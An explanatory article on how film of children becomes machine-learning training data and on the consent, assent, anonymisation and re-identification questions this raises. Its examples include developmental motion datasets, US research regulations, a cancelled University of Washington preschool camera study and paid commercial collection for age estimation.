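# Consent, privacy and anonymisation when children are filmed for machine-learning datasets

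## How does film of a child become training data?

Machine-learning software learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A system that judges how children move, behave or develop therefore needs many recordings of children, so researchers, schools and companies film them. One of the clearer motives is medical. In the general movements assessment, a trained observer watches about three minutes of film of a baby moving freely. Between the baby's third and fifth month, the observer looks for small "fidgety" movements, whose absence is a strong warning of neurological deficits such as cerebral palsy. Marschik, Kulvicius and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open video data sharing in developmental science and clinical practice* that software could bring this assessment to many more infants, but that researchers lacked a large shared collection of expert-labelled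 film for building and comparing such software.

Developers often reduce each recording to the positions of the child's joints and train the system on those positions alone. The resulting data are compact and contain no picture of the child. How well this protects the child's privacy depends on what can still be learned about the child from the joint positions.

### From the camera to the trained model

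South Korea screens young children with a standard developmental test, the K-DST, which relies on parents' answers to a questionnaire. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multiview child motor development dataset for AI-driven assessment of child development*, wanted recordings of the behaviour itself, so they filmed children aged 20 to 71 months performing tasks from the test. The paper reports 339 children in its abstract and 399 in its text. The second figure is probably right, because the three age groups (136, 106 and 157 children) add up to it.

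Each age group had four tasks. The youngest children climbed stairs, came down, threw a ball overhead and stood on one foot for a second. The oldest children's tasks included jumping over a rope. The researchers asked for at least five to ten attempts at each task, as far as the child's mood allowed, and three cameras recorded every attempt from the front, right and left. At this stage the data are ordinary colour video showing the child's face, clothes and surroundings, and anyone else in the shot. Cameras with microphones also record voices.

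The next step is pose estimation, in which software finds the positions of body joints in each frame of a video. Kim and colleagues ran OpenPose, a widely used program that returns 25 keypoints per person. A keypoint is a tracked body point, such as a knee or an eye, stored here as horizontal and vertical coordinates with a confidence score. One person's keypoints over successive frames, without the picture, form a skeleton sequence. The sequence leaves out the face, voice, clothing and room, although a few keypoints still mark the positions of the eyes, ears and nose.

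Raw skeletons need cleaning. OpenPose sometimes misses a joint, and Kim and colleagues discarded any skeleton without a neck. It also lists everyone in the frame without keeping track of who is who, so a helper standing beside the child produces a skeleton as well. To follow one person through the clip, the researchers linked each neck to the nearest neck in the previous frame. Finally they rewrote every position relative to the neck:

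x′ = x / frame width − x(neck)  
y′ = y / frame height − y(neck)

with the neck's own position expressed on the same scale. This removes the child's place in the picture. It does not remove the child's size: the formula divides by the dimensions of the frame and not by those of the body, and the camera distance was set by age group, so a taller child still has a longer skeleton than a shorter one of the same group.

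Experts then label the data with the answers the software is to learn from. Fifteen child-development experts scored the attempts 0, 1 or 2, with at least two judging each child together, and paediatricians reviewed the scores. For standing on one foot, 0 meant that the child could not do it even for a moment, 1 that the child staggered, and 2 that the child stood steadily. Labelling adds information about the child, whereas the earlier steps removed it. For example, a skeleton labelled 0 for this task records that a particular two-year-old could not yet stand on one foot. The experts gave that score to 35% of the youngest group's attempts at the task.

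For the last step, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of the four tasks a child was performing. The network treats the joints as connected points and follows them through time. They used only attempts with a score of 1 or 2. With all three camera angles, the network correctly identified the task in 93.94%, 87.50% and 96.31% of test clips in the three age groups, though these clips came from only 13, 8 and 14 children, none of whom were in the training data. The model can distinguish a hop from a long jump, but it does not grade a child's development, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work with the same scores. The finished model is a file of numerical weights shaped by the clips, not a collection of clips. The dataset itself is in open repositories.

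### How small the data become, and what stays in them

In Marschik and colleagues' work on infants, a five-second clip at 50 frames per second has 250 frames, each 1920 × 1080 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the clip contains about 1.56 billion numbers. The researchers kept 21 keypoints per frame, each with two coordinates, which makes 42 numbers per frame and 10,500 for the clip. The resulting skeleton sequence contains roughly 148,000 times fewer numbers than the film.

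*Deep learning empowered sensor fusion boosts infant movement classification* (2024) instead describes clips of the same length with 15 keypoints and each keypoint's velocity, giving 250 × 60 = 15,000 numbers per clip. The extra numbers add little information about the baby, because velocities can be calculated from the positions. Files this small are also easy to share. For *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026), researchers trained new classifiers on a public set of skeletons from 45 infants whom another team had filmed.

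Those numbers preserve the body's geometry and motion, including limb proportions, at least as they appear from the camera's angle. Many researchers rescale the skeletons to remove differences in size between babies, but scaling a whole skeleton by one factor doesn't change the ratio of thigh to shin. At Marschik and colleagues' frame rate, the numbers also preserve timing to within a fiftieth of a second. They retain much of a person's style of movement too, including gait, the way a person walks.

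The movement of a person's joints can show whether they are a child or an adult, even without the picture. *Kinder-Gator* (Aloba, Flores and colleagues, 2018) recorded ten children aged 5 to 9 and ten adults performing 58 movements in front of a Kinect, a games sensor that tracks 20 joints in three dimensions. In a separate experiment with four of the children and four of the adults, untrained viewers watched the joints as points of light and could tell children's movement from adults' significantly more often than chance. Telling one child from another is harder, and the evidence on it comes later.

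Researchers also have reasons to keep the film. Marschik and colleagues warn that sharing only skeletons discards a great deal of information, ties every later analysis to the program that extracted the keypoints, and may leave human assessors unable to do their work. A movement classifier can learn from skeletons, but pose-estimation software has to learn from pictures on which people have marked the joints by hand, so improving it for children requires pictures of children.

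### Why film of adults is not enough

Most pose-estimation software was trained on photographs of adults. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Proietti and colleagues, 2026) explains why this software is less accurate on babies. Infants have shorter limbs and a much larger head in relation to the trunk, and they adopt positions, such as legs folded over the chest, that large datasets of adults rarely include. In a neonatal ward, tubes, casts and carers' hands also hide some joints.

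The gap is measurable in older children too. In *Synthetic Child*, Zeng (2026) tested an adult-trained model on about 300 images of four children aged 7 to 12 at their desks. It scored 58.7 out of 100 on average precision, which measures how well predicted keypoints match hand-marked ones. After further training on computer-generated pictures of children at desks, it scored 71.2. Four children is a very small sample, and some of the gain may come from the desks, because the generated pictures matched the test images in setting as well as in body shape. Still, Zeng needed photographs of real children only for testing, not for training, which makes the approach attractive wherever filming is the obstacle.

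Software trained on adults is, however, usable on children for some purposes. Jahn, Flügge and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of marker-less 2D image-based methods for infant pose estimation*, compared programs on 4,500 frames of 31 infants. The best adult-trained program was also the best on babies, and two programs that other teams had built specially for infants did no better. *Validation of markerless video-based gait analysis using pose estimation in toddlers* reports that, when toddlers walked, OpenPose agreed closely with a reference system on the timing of steps (a correlation of 0.96) and less closely on their length (0.79). But Jahn and colleagues also found that accuracy rose significantly once they retrained the best program on their own infants. Since the specialised infant programs had shown no advantage on a new laboratory's film, the practical lesson is for a laboratory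 to collect its own, which means filming more children.

Even with better keypoints, a classifier needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to recognise. *ToddlerAct*, a collection of film of children under three, was built because existing action datasets concentrate on adults, who do not provide natural examples of a two-year-old pausing on each stair. *Markerless Motion Capture for Human Movement Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that most studies used ready-made software without modifying it, and that researchers had tested this software on adults more than on any other group.

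### Four ways of obtaining film

Research sessions give the collector the most control. Marschik and colleagues used recordings of 51 typically developing infants, whom a laboratory in Graz, Austria, had filmed seven times each between 4 and 16 weeks of age. The recordings yielded 19,451 five-second clips, or about 27 hours. Parents had received an explanation of the procedures and agreed in writing. Sessions can also take place in hospitals. Cardinale and colleagues used film of 46 preterm infants in Ancona, Italy, taken shortly before the babies went home by a camera about half a metre above the crib. Some researchers offer a small payment, such as the $10 gift card that each participant in Kinder-Gator, child or adult, received.

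Schools and nurseries bring many children together in one place, doing what they ordinarily do. BabyView, a project that records young children's everyday surroundings from the child's own viewpoint, has released a preschool dataset alongside its main collection from families. In a group setting, a camera meant for one child will also film others. Researchers may also use a nursery only to find participants. Kim and colleagues recruited through daycare centres and kindergartens, as well as through clinics and internet communities.

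Families, paid or volunteer, can do the filming themselves. For *ChildLens*, Suffo, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 62 children in Germany, aged 3 to 5, a vest with a built-in camera and microphone, and gave their parents a short list of activities to include, such as reading a book together. The families recorded 109 hours at home. The camera points outward, so it mostly records other people and the rooms of the house, and captures little of the child except their voice and hands. Because the recordings are sensitive, researchers must apply for access. Parents can also film the child directly with a phone. For *Mobile Device-Based Video Screening for Infant Head Lag*, parents took 270 videos of 41 high-risk infants, and these videos focus on the infants' bodies.

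The remaining source is video already online. In *Computer vision to automatically assess infant neuromotor risk*, Chambers, Seethapathi and colleagues (2020) used YouTube videos of babies as their database of healthy movement, against which to compare infants at risk. Kim and colleagues mention another collection of infant videos, covering 18 actions, taken from Instagram and YouTube. Online video is cheap to collect and varied, but no researcher meets the parent to explain the project, and the person who posted the video presumably had a different audience in mind.

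### Six terms

Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A ChildLens recording in which a mother calls her son by name in their living room is a clear example.

Pseudonymisation means removing or replacing direct identifiers, such as names, when the person can still be traced with further information. *A multi-task full-body motion capture and ground reaction force dataset of children* (2026) contains movement records of 43 children and adolescents under participant codes. If the laboratory still holds a list matching codes to names, the records are pseudonymised, even though the dataset's description calls the codes anonymous.

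Anonymisation goes further by changing data so that no one reasonably likely to try could identify the person. Kim and colleagues' count of 68 boys and 68 girls in their youngest group is anonymous in this sense. It is much less clear whether a skeleton sequence can be anonymous, and laws set their own tests for anonymity.

Re-identification means working out who a supposedly unnamed record is about. A teacher who recognised a pupil in a coded clip by the way the child hopped would have re-identified that pupil. Institutions must sign an agreement forbidding re-identification before their researchers can use BabyView.

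Parental permission is a parent's or guardian's agreement to let a child take part. Research rules distinguish it from consent, which people give for themselves, though many scientific papers call both "informed consent". In the Korean project, all caregivers gave written permission. Kim and colleagues also state that the hospital's ethics board (the committee that must approve research on people) had waived the requirement for informed consent. They do not explain how these two statements fit together.

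Assent is the child's own agreement to take part, which requires more than not objecting. A four-year-old who hears what a camera vest does and says yes to wearing it has assented, but standing quietly while an adult fastens the straps is not enough.

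## What must parents be told and agree to before a child is filmed for research?

In the United States, what parents must be told and agree to depends first on who pays for the filming. The federal rules on research with children, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), cover projects that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports, at home or abroad. They do not cover a company that films children with its own money. Some universities choose to apply federal research rules more widely. The University of Washington's *Worksheet Children*, a guide for its ethics board, applies them to every study, regardless of funding.

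For these purposes, a child is anyone too young under local law to consent to the study's procedures. In most states, that means anyone under 18.

Observing public behaviour, including by filming it, is exempt from the full requirements if the researchers' records contain no identifiers, or if disclosure could not harm the people observed in certain ways, such as by damaging their reputation. HHS explains that when those people are children, the exemption ends once the researchers take part in the activity. Filming a playground from a bench might therefore be exempt, but not if the researcher asks the children to hop.

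Where the rules apply, a parent or guardian must normally give permission. Researchers must give the parent the same information they would give an adult deciding whether to take part. A child who is capable of assent must usually agree as well.

### What researchers have to explain

Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets the general requirements for informed consent. Researchers must use language that the parent understands and allow time for discussion. They must open with a short summary of the main reasons for and against taking part, and provide whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. They may not ask parents to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. The parent normally signs a form that the ethics board has approved, and keeps a copy.

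The section also lists nine basic elements:

1. that the project is research, with its purpose, procedures and expected duration, and which procedures are experimental;
2. the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
3. the benefits that the child or others can reasonably expect;
4. any alternative treatments that might be better for the child;
5. how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential;
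6. for research of more than minimal risk, whether compensation or treatment is available after an injury;
7. whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
8. that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or stopping carries no penalty;
9. whether the researchers might remove identifiers from the data and then reuse them or pass them on without asking again.

The ninth element matters most for training data. A single sentence in a form can allow people the parent has never heard of to reuse the data for years, if the researchers first remove the identifiers. That may mean deleting the names from a table of test scores, but in a video the child's face is itself an identifier.

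Where appropriate, researchers must also tell parents about other listed items, such as the consequences of withdrawing and whether they will receive individual results, like their child's scores on developmental tasks. One item concerns commercial profit, but it covers only biological samples such as blood. No listed item requires researchers to say that they may sell a model trained on a child's film, although a reasonable parent would probably want to know.

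Researchers can instead seek "broad consent" to store and reuse identifiable material collected for another study or for a non-research purpose, such as clinical film. They must then describe the kinds of future research, the kinds of institution that might receive the material and how long it may be stored, which can be indefinitely. They must also warn parents that they may never be told about particular studies, including some they would have refused. These requirements are more explicit about recipients and storage than the nine elements of consent for an ordinary study.

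### Minimal risk, and one parent or two

The number of parents who must agree depends largely on risk. Research involves minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no more probable or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The ethics board assigns each study to one of four categories.

| Section | What the board must find | Permission |
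|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | One parent can be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, justified by a likely direct benefit to the child and at least as favourable a balance as the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk and no direct benefit, but experiences similar to those the child already has, and a likely gain in vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Both parents |
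| 46.407 | None of the above, but a reasonable chance to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children; the health secretary must also approve | Both parents |

One parent is enough even in the last two categories if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

Climbing stairs in front of a camera is clearly part of ordinary life, but the risk from the recording is harder to classify. Children often appear in school photographs and family videos, which supports calling the risk minimal. HHS also lets boards take protective measures into account, so secure storage with a deletion date can lower the assessed risk. But few children have a file that pairs their face with a developmental score, and nobody can recall such a file after strangers have downloaded it.

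The risk classification can determine whether a project goes ahead. If a board judged that publishing the faces of healthy children involved more than minimal risk, section 46.406 would be a poor fit, because it requires research to produce knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Only the rarely used route through the health secretary would remain. Researchers who want public release therefore have a practical reason to limit what they publish.

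### When a board can waive permission

An ethics board may waive parental permission on the general ground in section 46.116(f) if it finds all of the following:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use it in a non-identifiable form.
- The waiver will not harm the children's rights and welfare.
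- The families will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

The board can also waive parental permission on two narrower grounds. The first covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. The second covers children whom parental permission would not reasonably protect, such as neglected or abused children, but the board must then require another safeguard instead.

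The main obstacle to a consent waiver for filming in a preschool is showing that the research would be impracticable without one, since parents come to the door every day and researchers can ask them. One missing form can make it difficult to film a whole class, but waiving consent for that reason would take the choice away from parents because some of them might refuse. If a parent has declined broad consent, the board also may not waive consent for storing or reusing the same material.

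HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* describe opt-out letters, which ask parents to reply only if they object, as "not consistent with the regulatory requirement" for parental permission. A school study may use such a letter only if the board has waived permission, and the letter is then an extra courtesy that the board may require. The guidance is not binding and predates the 2018 revision of the rules, but the regulation itself defines permission as the parents' agreement, which an unanswered letter does not provide.

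### The Declaration of Helsinki

Many medical researchers also follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles, last revised in October 2024. The declaration is not itself a law. It addresses medical research, so it fits a study of infant movement better than one of classroom teaching.

The Declaration is stricter than the US rules in some ways that matter for film. Researchers must disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest, neither of which is among the nine US elements. They must also obtain consent for the foreseeable later use of identifiable or re-identifiable data, which includes footage stored without a name if someone could still work out who the child is. When research offers a child no personal benefit, the Declaration permits only minimal risk and minimal burden, whereas section 46.406 allows a minor increase over minimal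 risk. But the Declaration lets an ethics committee approve research on stored data when obtaining consent is impossible or impracticable.

### What a form for training video should contain

A parent could receive all nine elements of consent information that US rules require and still not know whether the laboratory will keep the film. The requirement to tell parents what a reasonable person would want to know has to cover such omissions.

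The consent form should state whether the recording includes sound and who will appear in it, since a camera in a living room also picks up brothers, sisters and visitors. It should also state whether the researchers will keep the original video, the skeletons produced by pose estimation, the experts' scores or all of these. A team may keep the video even after extracting the skeletons.

Researchers should tell parents plainly what the model is for. "AI research" could mean software that looks for early signs of cerebral palsy or that guesses the ages of social-media users, and a parent may welcome one and reject the other. The consent form should treat the data and the finished model separately, because a laboratory can keep its videos private and still publish or sell the model. Parents should also know if a company may profit from either.

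The consent form should give an end date for storage and, if researchers cannot undo the child's contribution after a certain point, a deadline for withdrawal. It should not present anonymisation as a guarantee. Researchers can promise to remove names, blur faces or withhold the video, but they cannot promise that nobody will ever recognise the child in what remains, or that they can retrieve copies others have downloaded.

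The University of Auckland's *Consent Form* (2024), for a study of children's and young adults' gait, gives parents four options for public sharing: nothing (the default), processed motion data only, motion data with face-blurred video, or motion data with unblurred video. The study uses OpenCap, a web-based movement-analysis tool hosted by Stanford University. Parents can withdraw traceable data for up to 13 months after signing, and the researchers will destroy the data ten years after the child turns 16, which is about 20 years of storage for a six-year-old. The form also warns that the investigators cannot control later uses of publicly shared data.

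Even this form, whose ethics-approval date and number were still blank, has weaknesses. One paragraph limits access to the study's investigators, but a later one gives the OpenCap development team access to the videos. The OpenCap part is written for adults signing for themselves, so a parent agrees to the sharing of "my videos" when the videos show the child.

The difference between vague and specific wording is easiest to see side by side. Both of the following clauses are invented for illustration. The vague one might read:

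> Your child's data may be used to develop AI tools and may be shared with partners for future research. All data will be anonymised, and you may withdraw at any time.

A specific version might read:

> Two cameras will film your child walking and climbing stairs for about ten minutes, without sound. We will keep the film on a university server until 31 December 2029 and then delete it. Software will turn the film into a file of your child's joint positions, which we will keep until 31 December 2039. We will use both the film and the file to train a program that looks for signs of delayed walking. Approved researchers at other universities may receive the joint positions but not the film. We may sell the finished program to a company, and your family will not receive any of the money. The joint positions do not show your child's face, but someone with other recordings of your child might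 recognise them, so we cannot promise that the file is anonymous. Training begins on 1 March 2027. If you withdraw before then, we will delete everything. If you withdraw later, we will delete our own copies, but we may be unable to remove the data's influence on the program or to recover copies held by others.

The specific clause is much longer, and it restricts what researchers can do with the film. If they later want to estimate age from it, they will have to ask the parents again or go back to the ethics board. Researchers tend to prefer wording that leaves room for unforeseen uses, but parents cannot weigh a use that nobody has described to them. Adding a half-page summary at the front, which the US rules already require in some form, is a better way to handle the length than leaving out the details.

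### The University of Washington preschool study

In May 2026 the University of Washington abandoned a study that raised many of these points. Gail Joseph and the university's Cultivate Learning team wanted to develop AI tools that assess the quality of interactions between preschool teachers and children. According to the University of Washington's *Parent/Guardian Permission Form*, the team would film with a small camera worn by the lead teacher, a fixed camera in the classroom, or both. They would record each class for up to 150 minutes a visit, with up to four visits in a month, or ten hours in total. Trained staff would score the teaching, and the team would use the scored videos to train the models. The team also planned to study how individual children experienced the classroom.

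The form allowed cloud-computing providers to keep data for a limited period (for example, up to 55 days), but not to use the film to train their own models. It warned that an unauthorised person might gain access despite the team's efforts, and that the team might be unable to remove a child's data after using them to train a model.

Elsewhere it left much open. The list of uses began with "but not limited to". The photographed pages gave no deletion date for the university's own copies and referred only to university policy. They ruled out sharing recordings publicly yet allowed short clips in academic publications, with faces blurred "whenever possible", and a parent could reasonably find this contradictory.

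Cox (2026) first reported the story for 404 Media on 18 May, in *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI*. A parent told Cox that the form's vague language had left her with many questions, and that many families at the school were migrants who had received no form in their own language. If those parents could not read English well, the form did not meet the basic requirement of being understandable, regardless of its contents. Faith Boninger of the National Education Policy Center, who had seen only parts of the document, asked who might receive the data, how long the team would keep it and who was paying for the research.

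The published accounts conflict on how parents were to agree. In the first version of the article, Cox stated as fact that the programme was "presented as opt-out, rather than opt-in", meaning parents had to act to keep their children's recordings away from AI. 404 Media later amended the article to attribute that description to one parent and to add the university's position that a classroom could take part only with permission for all its children.

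The university's two spokesmen also described the procedure differently. Jackson Holtz told 404 Media that families could opt out, and that the researchers would exclude the entire classroom if even one did. That could mean silence counted as agreement. David Rey was clearer, writing in an email quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows* that the team was using informed consent and would have excluded a classroom "if any parent did not provide permission". By his account, an unreturned form would have stopped the filming.

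The parent got yet another account when she asked teachers and administrators, who said researchers would put stickers on children who opted out. She did not learn whether the camera would still record those children. The stickers would have been unnecessary if one refusal excluded the whole class. School staff may have misunderstood the plan, or the plan may have changed.

Rey's version is the most explicit and the only one that fits the federal rules without a waiver, and neither spokesman mentioned a waiver. But the parent's reading was understandable, because the photographed pages asked for permission and told parents they could decline without explaining what would happen if a family did not reply. The case therefore cannot safely be cited as a proven example of opt-out filming, although Privacy International's *Opt-out study involving bodyworn cameras in classrooms to train AI cancelled*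 presents it as one. Landymore's *Parents Explode in Fury at School's Plan to Constantly Film Their Children* also kept the opt-out account, and "constantly" overstates a plan to film on four mornings in a month.

Holtz said the university had ended the study because of parents' early responses, and described the contact with families as initial outreach. Rey said the team was still looking for sites.

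### Should silence ever count as agreement?

The best argument for opt-out consent is that many parents who have no objection never return an opt-in form. CYFAR's *Waiver of Consent*, from a US programme for children and families at risk, notes that opt-out consent may produce a higher response rate, though some researchers consider it ethically questionable. If the parents who don't return opt-in forms mostly work long hours or read little English, their children will be underrepresented in the dataset, and software trained on it may work less well for them.

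That concern is legitimate, but opt-out is a poor way to address it because the families it adds to the dataset are those least likely to have read and understood the letter. Translated forms, reminders and a conversation at pick-up time can bring in the same families with their knowledge. These methods cost more, and a few parents will still not answer, but the researchers will know that every family in the dataset agreed.

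The University of Oregon's *Passive Parental Consent (opt-out consent)* requires researchers to obtain a waiver and send parents a full written explanation at least two weeks in advance, without relying on the child to carry it home. The university advises against opt-out consent when researchers record participants because, it says, Oregon law prohibits recording people without consent. Other states have different recording laws, but treating recordings more strictly makes sense there too. A parent's silence is too weak a basis for identifiable video, which can be copied and reused for years, whereas an anonymous questionnaire can do little harm to a child whose parent missed the letter.

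### The children whose parents said no

Even if a study requires every parent's agreement, it can still film children who don't have permission. A teacher wearing a camera turns towards whoever is speaking, and a child without permission can walk into the picture. Unless someone removes that child's images and skeleton data, both enter the dataset.

Excluding the whole class if one family refuses, as the University of Washington proposed, is the cleanest solution, but it can put pressure on parents to agree. A teacher who was looking forward to the coaching may work out which family refused, and parents who foresee this may sign to avoid seeming difficult. Researchers can reduce this pressure by collecting the forms themselves and telling the school only whether the class will take part.

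Stickers let the project continue, but they only identify the children whose images researchers need to remove later. The camera still records the child, staff may watch the footage while editing it, and the child's voice remains unless someone edits that too. A sticker also singles the child out in front of classmates. A fixed camera aimed at one corner works better if children can avoid that corner without missing an activity they would otherwise have joined. Moving a child to another room for the morning protects the recording but disadvantages the child, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that refusal carries no penalty.

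If researchers keep and analyse footage of a child bystander, the child is effectively a participant, and without a consent form the researchers lack the parental permission they need.

### Pressure from schools and payment to parents

HHS guidance distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat of harm, from undue influence, which often takes the form of an excessive reward. Influence can also be subtle. Students may feel pressed to join a study because everyone else in the class has. Parents are open to similar pressure because they depend on the preschool's goodwill and find it harder to refuse a teacher they see every morning than a stranger who writes to them. The Washington form stated that refusing would not affect a child's enrolment or standing. This assurance is necessary, but it works better when someone outside the school makes the request and parents can take the form home to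 think it over.

Payment is common and generally acceptable to HHS, which applies the same principles to parents as to adult participants. The amount should be fair, and the form should explain what a family receives if it stops early. In longer studies, researchers should pay in stages so that families do not stay only to collect the money. Because the same sum means more to a poor family than to a rich one, ethics boards have to consider who is likely to be asked as well as the amount. Studies of children raise a further difficulty, because the parent may receive the money for putting the child's face in the dataset.

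Companies have paid parents to film their children for age-estimation systems. 404 Media's *Google Contractor Pays Parents $50 to Scan Their Childrens' Faces* describes an online notice from the Canadian company TELUS, which said it was working for Google. The notice offered parents $50 to film their children wearing props such as hats and sunglasses, and listed eyelid shape, skin tone and facial geometry among the data to be collected. Google confirmed to 404 Media that the collection was part of its work on verifying users' ages. The project ran from November 2023 to January 2024, according to The Debrief's *Data Solutions Provider TELUS International is Paying $50 for Images of Kids*.

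Biometric Update's *To grow biometric datasets, Google and Telus will pay $50* describes a project in which parents filmed their children, aged 13 to 17. Parents had to make 11 videos of no more than 40 seconds each. A Google representative guided them on a call and checked the child's identity document. The companies could keep the data for up to five years from collection or from the end of the study. Google said that it had required parental consent, explained how it would use the material and let participants delete their data at any time. These terms are clearer on storage and deletion than the photographed pages of the Washington form. The $50 figure comes from the project notice, not from Google's statement.

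Commercial data collection from children has continued. *Age assurance AI* (Nemzer, 2026), a marketing article by a director at TELUS Digital, describes a project with more than 450 participants aged 3 to 18, with guardians present at the sessions. It also describes a project that gathered over 80,000 images and videos from more than 7,000 people in at least 45 countries, about a tenth of them minors. Nemzer does not name the clients or say what the families received. In September 2026, TELUS Digital was also seeking parents of 13-to-17-year-olds in the United Kingdom for a half-hour online task supporting age verification. The advertisement (TELUS Digital, 2026) describes the task as confirming identity details and is not evidence of filming.

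Nemzer also writes that the company has all data "fully anonymized" before they enter a machine-learning pipeline. Parents should treat that phrase with caution, because software that estimates age from faces has to be trained on faces, and a classmate can still recognise a teenager's selfie after the name is removed. In federally funded research, an ethics board would have to examine such a statement, along with the $50, before any parent saw the form. The federal research rules don't require this review when a company pays for its own filming.

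## What say does the child have, and can permission be withdrawn after training?

In US research, if the ethics board requires a child's assent and the child declines, that decision overrides the parent's permission, according to HHS's *Research with Children Frequently Asked Questions*. The child cannot join without a parent's permission unless the board has waived that requirement. A child's refusal can stop filming, but it has much less force over a recording that already exists.

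### When is a child able to assent?

The federal rules set no minimum age for assent. The ethics board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and it may judge all the children in a study together or one at a time. The University of Michigan's *Child Assent Guidelines* (2024) give seven as the age at which children gain abilities that could allow them to assent, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Dissent Procedures* suggests that researchers read a script even to children under seven and ask whether they agree. Assent gains weight as children mature. *A Tale of Two Capacities*, which compares research guidelines, notes that for adolescents close to adulthood it can become a kind of second consent alongside the parent's.

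HHS also expects researchers to explain more as children get older. Teenagers who understand as well as adults should receive roughly the information an adult would. With younger children, researchers may concentrate on what taking part will be like, how long it will last and whether anything will hurt. That advice suits a blood test, which is over in a minute. But a four-year-old who understands that she will be filmed climbing the stairs does not understand that the film may be used to train software for the next twenty years, so she has agreed only to the filming.

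Researchers disagree about whether young children can assent meaningfully, and *Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Some hold that only older children can. But a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues found that children as young as two express preferences without words, although parents doubted that children could make safe choices before about five. These positions are compatible because, as *Children and bioethics* points out, refusing takes less understanding than agreeing. For example, a toddler can refuse to be filmed by pulling off a camera vest, without knowing what research is.

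### Asking a young child, and recognising a refusal

In a script for classroom research in Sheffield Hallam University's *Guidance on gaining children's consent*, the researcher tells children that she may be video recording, that their grown-ups have said it is all right, that they do not have to take part and that they can stop at any time. The wording is clear, but mentioning the grown-ups' approval may make it harder to say no. *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks*, which concerns stored tissue, not film, warns that children may stay silent if they feel intimidated after their parents have agreed, and urges extreme caution before going ahead. In some minimal-risk school studies, HHS allows researchers to ask the children first and send the request for permission home with those who say yes.

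*Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood* describes a 2026 trial of a teaching app with children aged 4 to 6. Research assistants used pictures to help explain the activities to each child, and gave the four-year-olds simpler explanations than the older children. If a child refused aloud, left the activity area or stayed disengaged, the assistants did not make the child continue.

Mills and colleagues used an illustrated "assent mat" to tell children their rights and let them set the terms on which they joined in. They worked with more than 600 children and young people, aged 3 to 15, on games that teach everyday law. For part of the project, three schools sent parents opt-out letters, and no family opted out. In the sessions, though, children used the mat to choose whether, when and how far to take part. This is the researchers' own account of a tool they designed, but it is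 a good reason not to treat parents' silence as evidence of what their children want.

Guidance conflicts on whether children should give assent in writing. The US National Institutes of Health, in *Research Involving Children*, prefers written assent forms when possible. Kelly and colleagues' review found written forms inappropriate for children up to the age of eight. In HHS's *Appendix A*, an advisory committee to the department described many children's signatures as "developmentally inappropriate and therefore meaningless". The regulations do not require a signature, and for a preschooler, a researcher's note that the child said yes is usually better evidence. Filming the answer would be awkward because the camera would have to start before the child had agreed to be filmed.

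A child's refusal can be hard to recognise. Mills and colleagues list silence, hesitation and playful or nonsensical answers among the possible signs, and add that children often believe they must continue once they have agreed. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Assent in Research* advises researchers to observe a preschooler's usual behaviour beforehand, which can help them distinguish a habit such as fidgeting from a change that may signal unhappiness, such as a talkative child going quiet.

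Vanderbilt suggests telling parents that researchers will take a break of five to ten minutes if a toddler whines, cries or has a tantrum. Its wording for the ethics board is stricter, stating that researchers will discontinue the procedures if a child cries or refuses to cooperate. Because the two conflict over crying, a laboratory that uses both should decide which rule it will follow.

Infants cannot assent. Valdes, Lutri and colleagues, in *Infant frontal alpha asymmetry predicts social attention*, did not seek assent because they judged the children too young for it to be meaningful. An infant's distress still matters, though it is ambiguous. *Going the Extra Mile*, on cystic fibrosis research, notes that most babies and toddlers cry during blood tests, so researchers can hardly tell whether the crying amounts to withdrawal. Filming is an easier case because the camera causes no pain.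 If a contented baby begins to cry on the mat, the researcher can stop, let the parent comfort the baby and try again later. Continuing would gain little, since observers cannot use film of a crying baby for the general movements assessment.

Researchers should also decide in advance what to do with footage they shot before a child stops taking part. For example, a child might walk away after the cameras have recorded three attempts at the stairs. If she was bored, keeping the recordings seems fair, but if she objected to the camera, the laboratory should delete them.

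### When can a board dispense with assent?

The University of Michigan (2025) lists three grounds in the federal rules:

- The children's capability is so limited that researchers cannot reasonably consult them.
- The research offers an important direct benefit to the child's health or well-being that is available only through the research.
- The study meets the general conditions for waiving consent.

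The limited-capability ground covers infants. The direct-benefit ground rarely fits the collection of training data, because the child being filmed usually gets nothing from it. Researchers are most likely to apply the general waiver too broadly. The HHS committee gives the example of a study of whether sample questions change what adolescents ask their doctors, where explaining the study would distort the result. Gait studies raise a similar worry, because a child who knows that researchers are studying her walk may walk differently. But the researchers can still ask whether she minds being filmed, without mentioning her walk.

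The committee also said that researchers should ask a child to decide only if they intend to honour the decision. It called asking and then ignoring the answer "unacceptable". When adults will decide regardless, they can still ask what the child thinks, as long as they do not promise to follow it.

### Can parents decide for a future adult?

Even when researchers seek a child's assent properly, the parents still decide about the long-lasting record. Those who think this acceptable point out that parents often make lasting decisions about surgery, schooling and religion, and that society generally allows them to as long as they act within the child's best interests. Researchers cannot ask the adult the child will become. If they had to wait for that person's agreement, they could not study infants at all, and software for children would still be trained on data from adults.

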